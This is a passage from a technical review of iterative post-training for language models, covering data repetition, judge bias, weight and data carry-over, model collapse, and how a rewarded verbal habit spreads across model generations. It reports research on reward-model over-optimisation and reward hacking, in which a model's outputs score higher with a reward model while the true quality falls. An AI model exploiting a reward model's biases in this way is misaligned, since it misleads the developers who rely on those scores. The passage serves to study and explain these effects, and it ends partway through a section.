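Direct evidence that repetition narrows a model's style is harder to find. In the Olmo3-7B runs, the model's uncertainty about the next token fell as the passes increased, as one would expect if it were settling into fewer ways of writing. The range of problems it could solve did not shrink, however. The share solved in at least one of several attempts rose from 40.1% after one pass to 73.7% after 32, and was still 71.5% after 128. For Qwen3-8B, that share did fall, from 70.9% after 16 passes to 61.4% after 128. These are maths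 and science questions with a single right answer, so a much larger loss of variety in essays or conversation could leave the scores unchanged.

### When a related model decides what is high-quality

Meta does not say how it decided which sources were high-quality. If it used its filtering scores, one of them came from Llama 3 checkpoints grading data that other Llama 3 checkpoints had largely written. If those grades are biased, repeating the sources they favor may make the model train four times on bad examples that filtering alone would have let through once.

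The error can then grow with each round. Suppose the judge overrates answers that begin by restating the question. A source full of such answers gets a high score and a high repeat factor, so the next model restates questions more often. If that model becomes the next judge, it is even more likely to treat restating the question as part of a normal good answer.

The formula for shares shows how fast the habit could spread. Suppose the habit appears in every answer from the favoured source and nowhere else, that source is 5% of the pool, and the team repeats it four times. The next model learns the habit at a rate of 17.4%. If each model then writes the whole of the next pool, and the judge's scores lead the team to repeat answers with the habit four times in each round, the rate rises to 45.7%, then 77.1%, then 93.1%. With a factor of 1.5 instead of four, it would reach 21% after four rounds.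 Real pools also contain older and human-written data, which slows the spread. But the average quality score would rise in every round, which would look like progress.

A reward model trained on human comparisons is less exposed than a checkpoint that grades answers by its own standards, because people add outside information. But annotators can only choose between the answers they are shown. If both answers restate the question, the comparison doesn't show whether they should. Apple's way of collecting preferences helps. For each batch, annotators compared answers from a committee of models trained by different methods, including the best models from earlier iterations, and Apple then retrained its reward model. Older and differently trained models are more likely to produce an answer that doesn't restate the question.

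Choosing weights by validation loss can cause the same problem even without a judge. Methods such as FastMix favour sources that make the validation answers more predictable. If last round's model wrote those answers, these methods will favour sources that resemble its output. At a minimum, the validation answers should come from people or from problems with known solutions.

Several other checks bring in outside information, and they differ in how much they can settle:

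- Known answers and program tests remain the most independent checks, unless the generator wrote the tests, as it did for Apple's synthetic coding data.
- Human raters can grade a random sample from each source without knowing where it came from. Apple used in-house raters as one of its checks before data entered the mix.
- A judge from another developer's model family has different biases in some respects, but it may share others, since many models learn from similar text and from one another's answers.
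- An ablation trains one model with the source at factor one and another with it at factor four, then compares them on tests that had no role in choosing the factor and that a program or a person grades.

The ablation deserves the most weight because it measures what the source does to a model, which can differ from how good its examples look, the thing all the others measure. Kopiczko and colleagues split an 8B model's solutions by whether the final answer was right, and trained Olmo3-7B on each set. After 16 passes, the model trained on wrong answers scored 29.3% on GPQA, and the one trained on right answers scored 23.4%. Their results on the two AIME tests were close. The wrong answers probably came from harder problems, and their reasoning was still worth learning from. But in the coding experiments of Zhou and colleagues, the gain fell almost in proportion to the share of wrong solutions.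 A correctness score would therefore have been a good basis for repeat factors in Zhou's experiments but a poor one in Kopiczko's, and it took training on the data to find that out.

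## Deciding which weights and old data to carry over

Once a team has chosen its new data and repeat factors, it has two more decisions to make before training. It can start from the last round's model or from an earlier checkpoint, and it can use only the newest data or pool them with data from previous rounds. Developers have combined these options in several ways:

| Model and stage | Starting weights | Training data |
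|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, up to version 3 | Pre-trained model | Samples from the previous version |
| Llama 2, later versions | Pre-trained model | Best samples from all earlier versions |
| Llama 3, DPO | The round's new SFT model | Mainly the latest preference batches |
| Nemotron-4, RPO | The previous run's model | One set of preference data |
| Qwen-CUA, SFT | The same early checkpoint every time | A mix revised after each round |

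*On-Policy Self-Training* carries over both the student's and the teacher's weights, trains on new problems in each round, and removes any that duplicate earlier ones.

Starting from the last model saves compute and keeps abilities that the new data do not cover, but it also keeps the accidental changes described earlier. A restart discards both, so the new model has to learn from its data everything that its predecessor learned in post-training. A team that restarts therefore has more reason to keep old data, as Meta discovered with Llama 2.

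### Llama 2's trouble with rhyme

For early versions of Llama 2, Meta took the answers for rejection sampling only from the previous version. Version 3, for example, trained only on samples from version 2. The models kept improving overall, but some abilities declined, and version 3 was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines in poems. Meta then added the best samples from all earlier versions and reports that this improved performance considerably and fixed the problem.

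The decline in rhyming, which Meta described as a kind of forgetting, must have come from good rhymes becoming rarer in the training data. Each version started from the pre-trained model, so version 3 never had version 2's weights and could not lose a skill stored in them. Suppose version 1 rhymed properly in 60% of its poems and version 2 in 30%, and rhyme did not affect the reward model's scores. A model trained to imitate version 2's samples would rhyme properly about 30% of the time, while one trained on equal shares from both versions would do so about 45% of the time. If the reward model scored good rhymes higher, selecting the best samples from the larger pool would help more.

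The evidence that including older samples reversed the decline is thin. Meta noticed the decline by examining outputs and published no figures for either the decline or the recovery. The reward model and the prompts also changed between versions, so the older samples may not fully explain the recovery. Still, the explanation is plausible, and in theories of model collapse the outcome also depends on whether new data replace old data or add to them.

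Training on samples from earlier rounds brings back the earlier models' faults as well as their skills. A team that keeps these samples can rescore them with its current reward model, because the original scores came from a weaker one.

### Why the reward model keeps old comparisons and DPO does not

Llama 3's reward model was trained on every batch of comparisons, while DPO used mainly the latest, because an older comparison can be useful for training a reward model but nearly useless for DPO.

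Old comparisons of which answer people prefer are worth keeping for reward model training, because the preference stays valid after the model that wrote the answers is obsolete. They also expose the reward model to a wider range of good and bad text. Meta kept public comparisons of other models' answers in the training mix for Llama 2's reward models. It saw no harm from them and thought they might make reward hacking harder. The reward models' accuracy was still rising as new batches arrived, which is another reason to keep old ones.

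DPO uses a comparison to change the probabilities of the two answers themselves. For a preferred answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, its loss is

$$L=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_r)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r)}\right]\right)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen reference model. If the current model would almost never write either answer, changing their probabilities has little effect on what it does write. Both old answers may also be worse than the model's present ones, in which case DPO promotes an answer that the model should have left behind.

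The loss also depends only on the difference between the two terms. If the preferred answer becomes half as likely and the rejected one a tenth as likely, the difference grows by $\ln 5$ and the loss falls, even though the model writes the preferred answer less often. The lost probability goes to other answers that nobody has compared. Nvidia saw this with Nemotron-4, where the probabilities of both answers kept falling during DPO even when the preferred one was good. It added an SFT term on the preferred answers to keep the model from moving too far from the preference data, which was especially important because the reference model had not written those answers. Meta added a similar term for Llama 3, with a weight of 0.2.

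Old comparisons can still influence the model indirectly. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) compares ordinary DPO on a fixed dataset with an iterative version that first trains a separate preference model and then uses it to judge new answers. The iterative version did better at every model size tested. This is surprising, because a preference model cannot add information to the data it learned from. The paper suggests that the separate preference model explains part of the difference. Llama 3 also used old comparisons indirectly, by training a reward model on them and using it to choose the answers for SFT.

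DPO sometimes works better with pairs written by another model than with fresh pairs from the model being trained. In *InCo-DPO* (2025), a lightly fine-tuned Mistral model did better with pairs from the much stronger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct than with its own. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, which had already been through full instruction tuning, did better with their own pairs. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) likewise finds that variety among the candidate answers matters most in an early stage of preference training. Using the model's own recent answers therefore probably becomes more important in later rounds.

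*SIMPLEMIX* (2025) reports that a model's own answers help mainly on tasks with a right answer, such as maths, and make little difference on open-ended tasks such as creative writing. A team with a limited annotation budget could therefore reasonably refresh its maths comparisons first. *InCo-DPO* found a benefit from outside pairs, but those came from a stronger model. A team's old pairs usually come from a weaker one, so that result doesn't support keeping them.

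### A controlled test of what to carry over

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested these choices in a small simulation. In each round, a 410-million-parameter model answered 1,000 prompts twice, a small reward model learned from comparisons of the answers, and RL trained the answering model against that reward model for 6,000 steps. A much larger "gold" reward model, with 7 billion parameters, replaced human annotators.

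Over-optimisation was easy to see because it makes the gold judge's score fall while the small reward model's score keeps rising. The researchers ran four rounds and repeated most configurations with eight random seeds.

| What carries over | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Latest batch, all batches, or a fixed-size sample from all batches | All batches worked best |
| Reward models | Latest one, mean or minimum of all scores, or average of all weights | Little difference with the smallest reward models |
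| Starting weights | SFT checkpoint, latest model, or a blend | SFT checkpoint was the most reliable |

Repeated rounds reduced over-optimisation. In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero once the model was about 200 nats from the SFT checkpoint. By the fourth round, models that restarted from that checkpoint kept positive scores at similar distances, however the researchers combined the preference data. The improvement levelled off after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four. These distances are far larger than the 12.8 nats calculated earlier for six rounds of best-of-ten selection, so the experiment shows what happens under very heavy optimisation.

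Pooling all preference data gave the highest gold scores, especially between 50 and 200 nats. But by the fourth round, the pooled reward model had 4,000 comparisons, while the other reward models had 1,000. Training on a fixed-size sample from all rounds worked only slightly better than training on the latest batch alone. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from having more comparisons, and a smaller part from covering earlier models' answers.

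Pooling also takes more compute each round. If every batch is the same size, training on all the batches so far in each of $R$ rounds means processing $R(R+1)/2$ batches in total instead of $R$. That is 10 instead of 4 in this experiment, and would be 21 instead of 6 over six rounds.

Keeping old reward models worked less well than keeping the data they were trained on. With reward models of 70 million parameters, averaging their scores or weights was not clearly better than using only the latest model. With 160 million parameters, using the mean or the lowest of their scores worked nearly as well as pooling the data by the fourth round, but it requires running every old reward model during RL.

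The choice of starting weights had the clearest effect. Models that continued from the previous round's weights over-optimised again in the second round, and their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Models that used the same sampling of preference data but restarted from the SFT checkpoint improved every round. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure partly to falling entropy, which left the models' answers too uniform for further training to find better ones.

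They also tried starting from a blend of the last round's initial and final weights:

$$\theta_k^{\text{start}}=(1-\eta)\,\theta_{k-1}^{\text{start}}+\eta\,\theta_{k-1}^{\text{end}}$$

Setting $\eta=1$ continues from the last model, while $\eta=0$ goes back to where the last round started. Blending the two gave steady improvement on average, but it did not recover the most over-optimised runs or match a full restart within four rounds. Blending worked much better with the larger reward model. The researchers suspect it could eventually overtake restarting, which limits how far optimisation can go because each round has to begin again.

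A short calculation shows why an early mistake is hard to undo. Suppose each round starts from the last model, and the KL penalty also measures distance from that model. If RL reaches the best trade-off between reward $r_k$ and penalty in every round, then

$$\pi_k(y)\propto\pi_{k-1}(y)\,e^{r_k(y)/\beta}$$

and after $R$ rounds

$$\pi_R(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\exp\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{k=1}^{R}r_k(y)\right)$$

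In chained rounds, every earlier reward model still influences the result. If the first one scored an answer two points too high, the next can cancel the error only by scoring it two points too low. With a restart from $\pi_0$, only the latest reward appears in the exponent, so retraining the reward model can correct the mistake. By the same calculation, four chained rounds with the same reward are equivalent to one round with a quarter of the penalty.

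Independent errors would partly cancel in the sum, which is one argument for continuing, but errors that the reward models share would add up. The simulation used small models and a gold judge that applied the same standard throughout, so the results are better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size in a large assistant.

### Carrying improvements through data alone

Alibaba restarts every SFT run of *Qwen-CUA* from the mid-training checkpoint (mid-training is a stage between pre-training and post-training). The aim is to pass on improvements through curated data and avoid what the developers call "inherited optimization drift". RL then continues from the new SFT model.

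Restarting discards the weight changes from the previous round's RL. In the final RL run, the score on held-out tasks rose from 0.734 to 0.770 after 800 updates, then fell to 0.762 after 1,000, and Alibaba kept the 800-update checkpoint. A further round would have to recover that gain through better demonstrations or another RL run. Alibaba did not report a comparison with continuing from the previous agent, so Qwen-CUA's success shows that restarting can work, but not that it works better.

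Restarting is also an established approach for reasoning models. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) describes developers who use each RL-trained model only to write examples, then fine-tune the original checkpoint on them to get a stronger starting point for the next RL run. The paper notes that long RL runs can become unstable and degrade a model's outputs, which is a good reason not to continue one run indefinitely.

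Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) give the most direct evidence that data can pass a model's improvement on to a fresh copy, in *A Model Can Help Itself*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own unfiltered answers to maths problems, with the updated model writing each new batch. Early batches used a lower temperature for sampling than for training, which reinforced the model's more likely choices. After 300 batches, they froze the resulting model and used its answers to train a fresh copy of the original. They tested each model trained on these answers on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems.

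| Student starts from | Who writes the answers | Solved on one attempt | Solved in at least one of eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | The student, as it improves | 65.0% | 87.6% |
| Original model | Frozen original model | 40.7% | 85.2% |
| Original model | Frozen improved model | 64.9% | 86.4% |
| Improved model | The student, as it improves | 67.8% | 87.4% |
| Improved model | Frozen improved model | 66.0% | 87.4% |

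The fresh copy almost exactly matched the continuous run on the first attempt but did slightly worse over eight attempts. The text alone could therefore transfer nearly all of the first-attempt improvement. Further training from the improved weights added one to three points.

The restart did not save compute, because the continuous run had to produce the improved generator first. The 300 batches also amounted to only 600 weight updates, far less training than several full rounds of post-training. Li and colleagues tested the continuous method on nine models, and only two showed clear gains on the overall average, including the one used in this experiment. The result shows that an improvement in maths can be passed on without carrying over the weights, but not whether a fresh copy has fewer unwanted habits than the model that generated its training data.

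The single pass and the chain of six rounds in *ABot-ER* can be compared across a broader set of abilities, and their averages were nearly equal. Both started from the same ancestor checkpoint and ended with a pass over the same data, but the chain had five times as much total post-training.

| Benchmarks | Single pass | Chain of six |
|---|---|---|
| Nine question-answering and pointing tests | 64.44 | 63.98 |
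| ET-Plan (complete plans) | 66.34 | 63.52 |
| EB-ALFRED (interactive planning) | 25.00 | 30.00 |
| EB-Habitat (interactive planning) | 48.67 | 51.67 |
| Mean of all twelve | 60.00 | 60.09 |

The single pass did better at answering questions and writing complete plans, while the chain did better at planning step by step in a simulator. The five-point gap on EB-ALFRED is 15 of 300 episodes, so it could be due to chance. But the chain led on both interactive tests, which makes a real difference more likely. If the difference is real, it may be because these tasks benefit from longer training.

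Earlier rounds were still useful, because the developers learned from failures in those rounds what to put in the final data. Once that data existed, a new model could skip most of the training that had led to it. The developers then trained four other models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, on the same data without repeating the rounds.

Data can carry forward a decline as well as an improvement. *Break Step* (2026) trains a fresh copy of the base model in each generation on text from the previous one, so only text passes from one generation to the next. The models still lose variety in their vocabulary, some much faster than others. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) uses the same kind of restart over ten generations to separate damage carried by data from changes that build up in the weights.

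### Nemotron-4's chain of preference runs

Nvidia did the opposite in Nemotron-4's three RPO runs, using each checkpoint as the next run's reference model as well as its starting point. Nvidia describes a single set of 300,000 preference examples for this stage, so the gains from the second and third runs probably came from further training without new information from annotators.

RPO trains the model to make the difference between two answers' log probabilities, relative to the reference model, match the difference in their reward scores. If one run fits this target exactly, then

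$$\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_r)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r)}\right]=r(y_c)-r(y_r)$$

Each run's target is defined relative to the model from the previous run, so the changes compound. If two answers differ by one point and $\beta$ is 0.5, one run multiplies the odds of the better answer by $e^2$, or about 7. Three runs multiply them by $e^6$, or about 400. Real training stops well short of fitting the target exactly, but it still tends to compound changes, like the chained RL in the calculation above.

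Nemotron-4 nevertheless kept most of its gains. Its GSM8K score rose from 88.5 after DPO to 91.1, 91.8 and 92.3 over the three runs. The first run provided about two thirds of that improvement, and 16.5 of the 18.2 points gained on IFEval. Nvidia's results therefore resemble the levelling off that Wolf and colleagues saw, but without the collapse.

Several things probably kept the chain from collapsing. Nvidia's reward model was as large as the model it trained, while the reward models in the simulation were much smaller than the models they trained. RPO also used answers written in advance, whereas in RL a model can keep searching for new answers that the reward model overrates. Finally, RPO trains toward a specific difference in probability, so the pressure to go further weakens once a run reaches that target.

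Nvidia did not compare the chain with three separate runs from the DPO checkpoint or with one longer run. Its scores are good evidence that a short chain can be safe with a strong reward model and a fixed dataset, but they are weak evidence on whether chaining was the best choice.

### Restarting after a mistake

*ABot-ER* restarted from the pre-trained model when its developers changed the coordinate format, the rules for acceptable sources, or the simulator-based planning data. They expected habits learned from the old format to interfere with the new one. When they only adjusted the proportions of the data, they continued from an earlier checkpoint.

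Some mistakes call for a restart. The developers found that the third round's training data included test trajectories from EB-ALFRED. They removed the three sources responsible, 23,565 records in all, but they had already trained the weights on them. They therefore started the fourth round from the pre-trained model. Continuing from the third round's weights with clean data might have reduced the influence of the test material, but the developers could not have been sure that it was gone.

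Restarting from the pre-trained model takes more time and compute than continuing from a checkpoint. The released model's first stage, which started from the pre-trained model, took about 615 GPU hours. The second stage took about 211, because it continued from a checkpoint of the first with less data and a much lower learning rate. To limit forgetting, the second stage also included data for abilities that had already levelled off. The developers kept the checkpoint's weights but reset the optimiser, which would otherwise have kept its running averages of past updates.

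The developers could also return to an earlier checkpoint instead of continuing from the latest one or starting over. In the fifth round, they had made a series of narrow repairs that improved different abilities at different checkpoints. For the sixth, they skipped those weights and went back to the fourth round's checkpoint, which was free of the contaminated data and already had most of the abilities they wanted. They could do this only because they had kept that checkpoint and a record of what had gone into it.

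## Loss of variety and diminishing gains over rounds

Training a model on text its predecessor generated can make its output less varied, even if every example is a good answer. Gains in accuracy also tend to shrink from one round to the next. Selecting which answers to train on causes part of both effects, because it removes unusual answers along with bad ones and leaves less for the next round to improve.

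### Model collapse

Research on lost variety began with unfiltered data. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) defines model collapse as a process in which each generation's output pollutes the next generation's training data. In early collapse, a model loses the rare parts, or tails, of the original data. In late collapse, its output has little in common with the original data and often varies far less.

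In their language-model experiment, the team fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small Meta model, on Wikipedia articles, which cut its perplexity from 115 to 34. The model then predicted the 64 tokens after each 64-token passage, and the next generation trained on those predictions. Generations that trained only on predictions still learned part of the task but did worse than the first model. Generations that also saw a random 10% of the original data declined only slightly. However, they trained for ten epochs instead of five, so the retained data may not explain the whole difference.

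The predictions were unfiltered and were generated with beam search, which searches for highly probable text and so narrows the data before training. Later generations of the model produced more text to which the first model assigned high probability, and also some that the first model would almost never have produced.

### The simplest case

The mathematics is easiest to follow with a normal distribution. Draw $n$ samples from it, fit a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood, and repeat. This estimate of the variance divides by $n$, which makes it slightly too small on average, so after $r$ rounds

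$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_r^2]=\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)^r\sigma_0^2$$

With 100 samples per round, 94% of the variance remains after six rounds and 37% after 100. With 100,000 samples, more than 99.99% remains after six rounds.

Shumailov and colleagues prove a related theorem for the unbiased variance estimate, which divides by $n-1$. The expected variance stays constant over rounds, but the variance in a single run still goes to zero with probability 1. This is possible because a few runs with very large variance keep the average constant. With 100 samples per round, the median run has only about 36% of its initial variance left after 100 rounds.

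These results do not transfer directly to post-training, which usually has a handful of rounds and far more than 100 examples. Post-training also filters the answers, which matters much more than sampling error. If a judge's scores follow a normal distribution, keeping the best of ten answers leaves 34% of the variance in scores after a single round, a bigger reduction than a hundred rounds of refitting with 100 samples each. Most of this reduction is intentional, since the team wants to remove low-scoring answers. The risk is that answers also become more alike in ways unrelated to quality.

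Rare answers can also disappear with little change in overall variance. Suppose that each round draws 100,000 unfiltered answers, that the next model copies their frequencies exactly, and that one kind of answer makes up 1 in 100,000. The first sample has a 37% chance of containing none, in which case this kind of answer cannot return. The chance that it has disappeared by the sixth round is 76%, compared with 7% for a kind of answer that starts out ten times as common. Restarting from the pre-trained model gives some protection, because that model may still produce the rare answer even if the sample contains no example of it. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) is about forecasting such losses from a single generation.

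### Replacing old data or adding to it

Most early collapse studies discarded the old data in each generation. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues compared this with keeping all the data. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, had each model write a new dataset of the same size, and trained the next model from scratch. The loss on held-out stories rose with each generation when new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the stories accumulated.

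Accumulating data also gives later models more to train on, so the team ran a control in which the latest model wrote as many stories as the accumulated set contained. Performance still declined, but more slowly.

The team proved a matching result for linear regression. Let $E_1$ be the error of the first model, which learns from real data. After $n$ rounds,

$$E_n^{\text{replace}}=nE_1,\qquad E_n^{\text{accumulate}}=E_1\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2}\le\frac{\pi^2}{6}E_1\approx1.64\,E_1$$

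Each round adds new noise. When data accumulate, round $i$ supplies only $1/i$ of the training set, so the squared error it adds shrinks as $1/i^2$, and the sum over rounds is finite. In the control, the squared error added each round shrinks only as $1/i$, so the sum grows without limit.

| Rounds | Error when replacing | Error with equally large sets from the latest model | Error when accumulating |
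|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 6.00 | about 2.5 | 1.49 |
| 100 | 100.00 | about 5.2 | 1.63 |

Accumulation worked less well for a generator of face images. Its error still rose slowly, and it stopped producing details such as glasses.

Later work mostly supports keeping original data. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) cites many studies in which adding to the original data, instead of discarding it, kept the error bounded. The review in *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes a theoretical result that requires a non-negligible share of real data. Decline may not be inevitable even without real data. In the simplified networks of *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks*, successive generations can settle on a stable, structured dataset.

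All of this research treats the original data as the target, so any departure from it counts as error. In post-training, however, the team wants the model to change, so keeping old answers also has a drawback.

### Rising accuracy, falling variety

Wu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Progress or Regress?*, studied a setting closer to post-training. They first fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on existing solutions to general-knowledge, maths or coding problems. In each later iteration, the latest model wrote 50 answers to every training problem, and they checked these against the known solutions. They then continued training with SFT on the right answers, DPO on pairs of right and wrong answers, or the two methods in alternation.

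Accuracy rose with every method. Mistral-7B's score on GSM8K went from 61.8% to 68.9% with SFT, 71.0% with DPO and 72.8% with both. Accuracy usually levelled off or fell slightly after four or five iterations.

Wu and colleagues also measured the variety of Mistral-7B's answers in three ways: the number of distinct word sequences, the similarity in meaning between answers, and the share of distinct equations in maths solutions. Variety fell on all three measures, among both right and wrong answers. They call this combination of better scores and declining wider abilities "self-improvement reversal".

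A model can lose variety even when a perfect check removes every wrong answer. Suppose it uses two methods equally often, and the first gives the right answer 90% of the time and the second 60%. Training only on the right answers multiplies the ratio of the first method's use to the second's by 1.5 each round. After six rounds, the model uses the first method 92% of the time, and its accuracy has risen from 75% to about 88%. But it now rarely uses the second method, which would matter on new problems where only that method works.

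Wu and colleagues tested this kind of transfer by training on GSM8K and testing on algebra problems from the harder MATH collection. Accuracy fell with SFT and with the alternating method, and rose with DPO. They argue that even the DPO gain came at the expense of the hardest problems, because the gap between the easiest and hardest levels widened. Their measure of this gap is

$$\frac{\text{accuracy on level 1}-\text{accuracy on level 5}}{\text{accuracy on level 1}}$$

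This gap can grow even if accuracy on hard problems doesn't fall. If accuracy on level 1 goes from 60% to 70% while level 5 stays at 10%, the gap grows from 0.83 to 0.86. The wider gap therefore shows that DPO helped more with easy problems, but it doesn't show that DPO made the model worse at hard ones.

The team also checked whether the models had learned to solve new problems. They took the test problems that a later model solved but the first fine-tuned model had missed, and gave the first model up to 64 attempts at each. It solved nearly all of them. For maths and code, this is good evidence that training mainly taught the model to pick answers it could already produce. It is weak evidence for the general-knowledge questions because they are multiple choice, and random guessing would almost certainly find the right option within 64 attempts.

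### Why a model's own judgement stops helping

If a model already produces the right answers and only has to choose them more often, its improvement depends on how well something can recognise them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turn this into a measurement. Let $J(f)$ be the average true score of answers from generator $f$, and let $f_g$ be the distribution of those answers after judge $g$ has selected among them. The generation-verification gap is

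$$\text{gap}(f,g)=J(f_g)-J(f)$$

If the next model's score comes within $\varepsilon$ of the selected answers' score, its improvement is within $\varepsilon$ of the gap. Without selection the gap is zero, which is consistent with Meta's failure to improve the largest Llama 3 model by training it on its own answers. In self-improvement, the same model is both $f$ and $g$, so it can improve only as far as it judges answers better than it writes them.

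A calculation shows why the gap closes. If a judge keeps 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, each round of selection multiplies the odds of a right answer by four. Starting from 50%, accuracy would reach 98% after three rounds. Even a mediocre judge would bring the model close to perfection if the judge's mistakes were random.

Real judges tend to accept the same mistake again and again. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time, makes one particular mistake 30% of the time, and gives various other wrong answers in the remaining 30%. The judge keeps 80% of the right answers and 20% of the various wrong ones. The outcome depends on how often it accepts the common mistake:

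| Round | Accuracy if the judge accepts the common mistake 80% of the time | Accuracy if it accepts it 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 1 | 51.6% | 49.2% |
| 2 | 55.7% | 50.1% |
| 3 | 56.8% | 48.1% |
| 6 | 57.1% | 39.7% |

In both cases, the first round brings most of the gain by removing wrong answers that the judge can detect. After that, only the right answer and the common mistake remain. Further rounds bring no gain if the judge cannot tell these two apart, and they gradually undo the improvement if it scores the mistake slightly higher.

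Song and colleagues observed this kind of plateau in Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The models solved GSM8K problems, judged their own solutions and trained on those they accepted. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for every model size.

That result alone would be weak support for the explanation, since improvement must stop, almost by definition, when selection no longer helps. Changes in the 7B model's answers are more informative. Over the rounds, the model became more likely to solve a problem within a few attempts but less likely to solve it within many. It had stopped finding right answers to some problems it used to solve. This loss disappeared when the team used known answers to judge the model's, but remained when they used the much larger Qwen-1.5-72B, which also accepted some wrong answers.

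Wu and colleagues saw variety fall even with known answers, which seems to conflict with this result, but the two teams measured different things. A model can still be able to solve a problem while using fewer methods or phrases, as in the two-method example above.

The size of the gap also depends on the task. On trivia questions, selection changed the accuracy of Qwen-2 models by less than one percentage point, probably because recognising a fact takes the same knowledge as recalling it. On small sudoku puzzles, which are easier to check than to solve, selection raised the 72B model's accuracy from 8.8% to 25.8%. The smaller models gained almost nothing, so even when a task is easier to check than to solve, selection helps only if the model can do the checking.

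A larger gap at the start does not guarantee a longer run of improvement. The 7B model's gap was initially 7.2 points when judgements were based on the probability of the word "Correct" and 4.1 when the model reasoned before giving a verdict, but the first method's gap fell to nearly zero after one round. Combining judging methods often helped. The 1.5B Qwen-2 model's gap was 5.3 points with one method, 2.8 with another, and 7.7 when an answer had to pass both.

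Benchmark scores can overstate this kind of progress. After the first round, the 7B and 14B Qwen-1.5 models improved by more than the gap allowed because they had learned to put their answers in the required format. A more flexible grader would have accepted their answers without that format.

### Longer runs with new problems

The experiments above reuse a fixed set of problems. In *LoopTool*, Zhang and colleagues changed the training data every round, and their 8B model kept improving at tool use, though by less each time. After a first-round gain of about five or six points, its accuracy rose from 71.2% to 73.0%, 74.3% and then 74.9%. A control model trained for the same number of steps on only the original data stopped improving by the second round and declined after the third.

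The new data consisted mostly of the current model's failures and variations on them. In the third round, repeating the failed examples instead of generating variations lowered accuracy from 74.3% to 73.4%. Training on tool use did little harm to other abilities. The final model scored 0.4 points lower than the original on a test of general knowledge but solved three more of the 30 AIME 2024 problems.

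In *LoopTool*, a 32B model wrote the variations and judged the labels, so the students did not improve unaided. Smaller students also gained less from the second round, which added 1.8 points for the 8B model but only 0.7 for the 0.6B model. The 0.6B model was less likely to find correct solutions during RL.

*On-Policy Self-Training* better tests what happens without outside help, since the model writes and checks its own problems. It varied the number of rounds up to 20 and measured how well Gemma 4 E2B answered MMLU questions without reasoning first.

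| Rounds | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 37.5% |
| 3 | 43.1% |
| 7 | 47.7% |
| 12 | 46.2% |
| 20 | 46.2% |

Accuracy peaked after seven rounds, even though every round used new problems. It did not collapse over the next 13 rounds of training on the model's own output. The drop of 1.5 points after the peak may be partly chance, because the seven-round score varied between random seeds with a standard deviation of 0.8.

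This stability probably depends on the teacher's weights being a moving average of the student's. When the teacher copied the student's latest weights instead, MMLU accuracy reached only 38.1%. Larger rounds did not help much, with accuracy highest at 285 generated problems per round and slightly lower at 570. The researchers could find the peak only because MMLU has known answers, and they leave the problem of deciding when to stop without such answers to future work.

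### Do fresh prompts, outside judges and human data prevent collapse?

Developers can argue that they never train models the way the collapse studies did, because they add new prompts, use judges other than the model itself, and keep some human-written data. The experiments support this argument for accuracy over a few rounds, but each precaution solves a different problem.

Of the precautions against collapse from training on unfiltered model output, keeping the original data has the most direct support, which comes from experiments by Shumailov and colleagues and by Gerstgrasser and colleagues. Only Shumailov's team tested this with human-written text; the original stories in Gerstgrasser's experiments came from GPT models. Both teams used very small language models and measured mainly how well those models predicted text. Keeping answers from earlier models is a weaker precaution than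 keeping human data. It can restore abilities that one of those models had, as Meta reported for Llama 2's rhymes, but it cannot restore anything already missing from the first model's answers.

An outside judge addresses the plateau, and its accuracy matters more than its size. Checking against known answers stopped the 7B Qwen model from losing solutions, while using a judge ten times the model's size did not. Zhou and colleagues also improved results over three rounds of video-game generation by running every game in a real engine. But Wu and colleagues show that correct verdicts do not preserve variety in methods or wording.

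The effect of fresh prompts is harder to isolate. They probably explain much of the difference between *LoopTool* and its control, but the full system also used corrected labels and a larger model to write the new examples. In *On-Policy Self-Training*, training with fresh prompts but no outside judge still reached a plateau.

For a general assistant, the largest gap in this evidence is open-ended writing, because scores on maths, code and factual questions are a poor measure of variety. A team that wants to preserve variety has to select for it, for example by keeping several different good answers to each prompt instead of only the highest-scoring one.

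## How a rewarded habit spreads from one model to the next

Answers can also become more alike because one habit spreads. If a judge scores answers slightly higher when they contain a certain phrase, more of those answers enter the next training set, and the next model uses the phrase more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes such a habit in a widely used product in unusual detail.

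### The goblins

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked to include them in the check. Since the launch, mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and mentions of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

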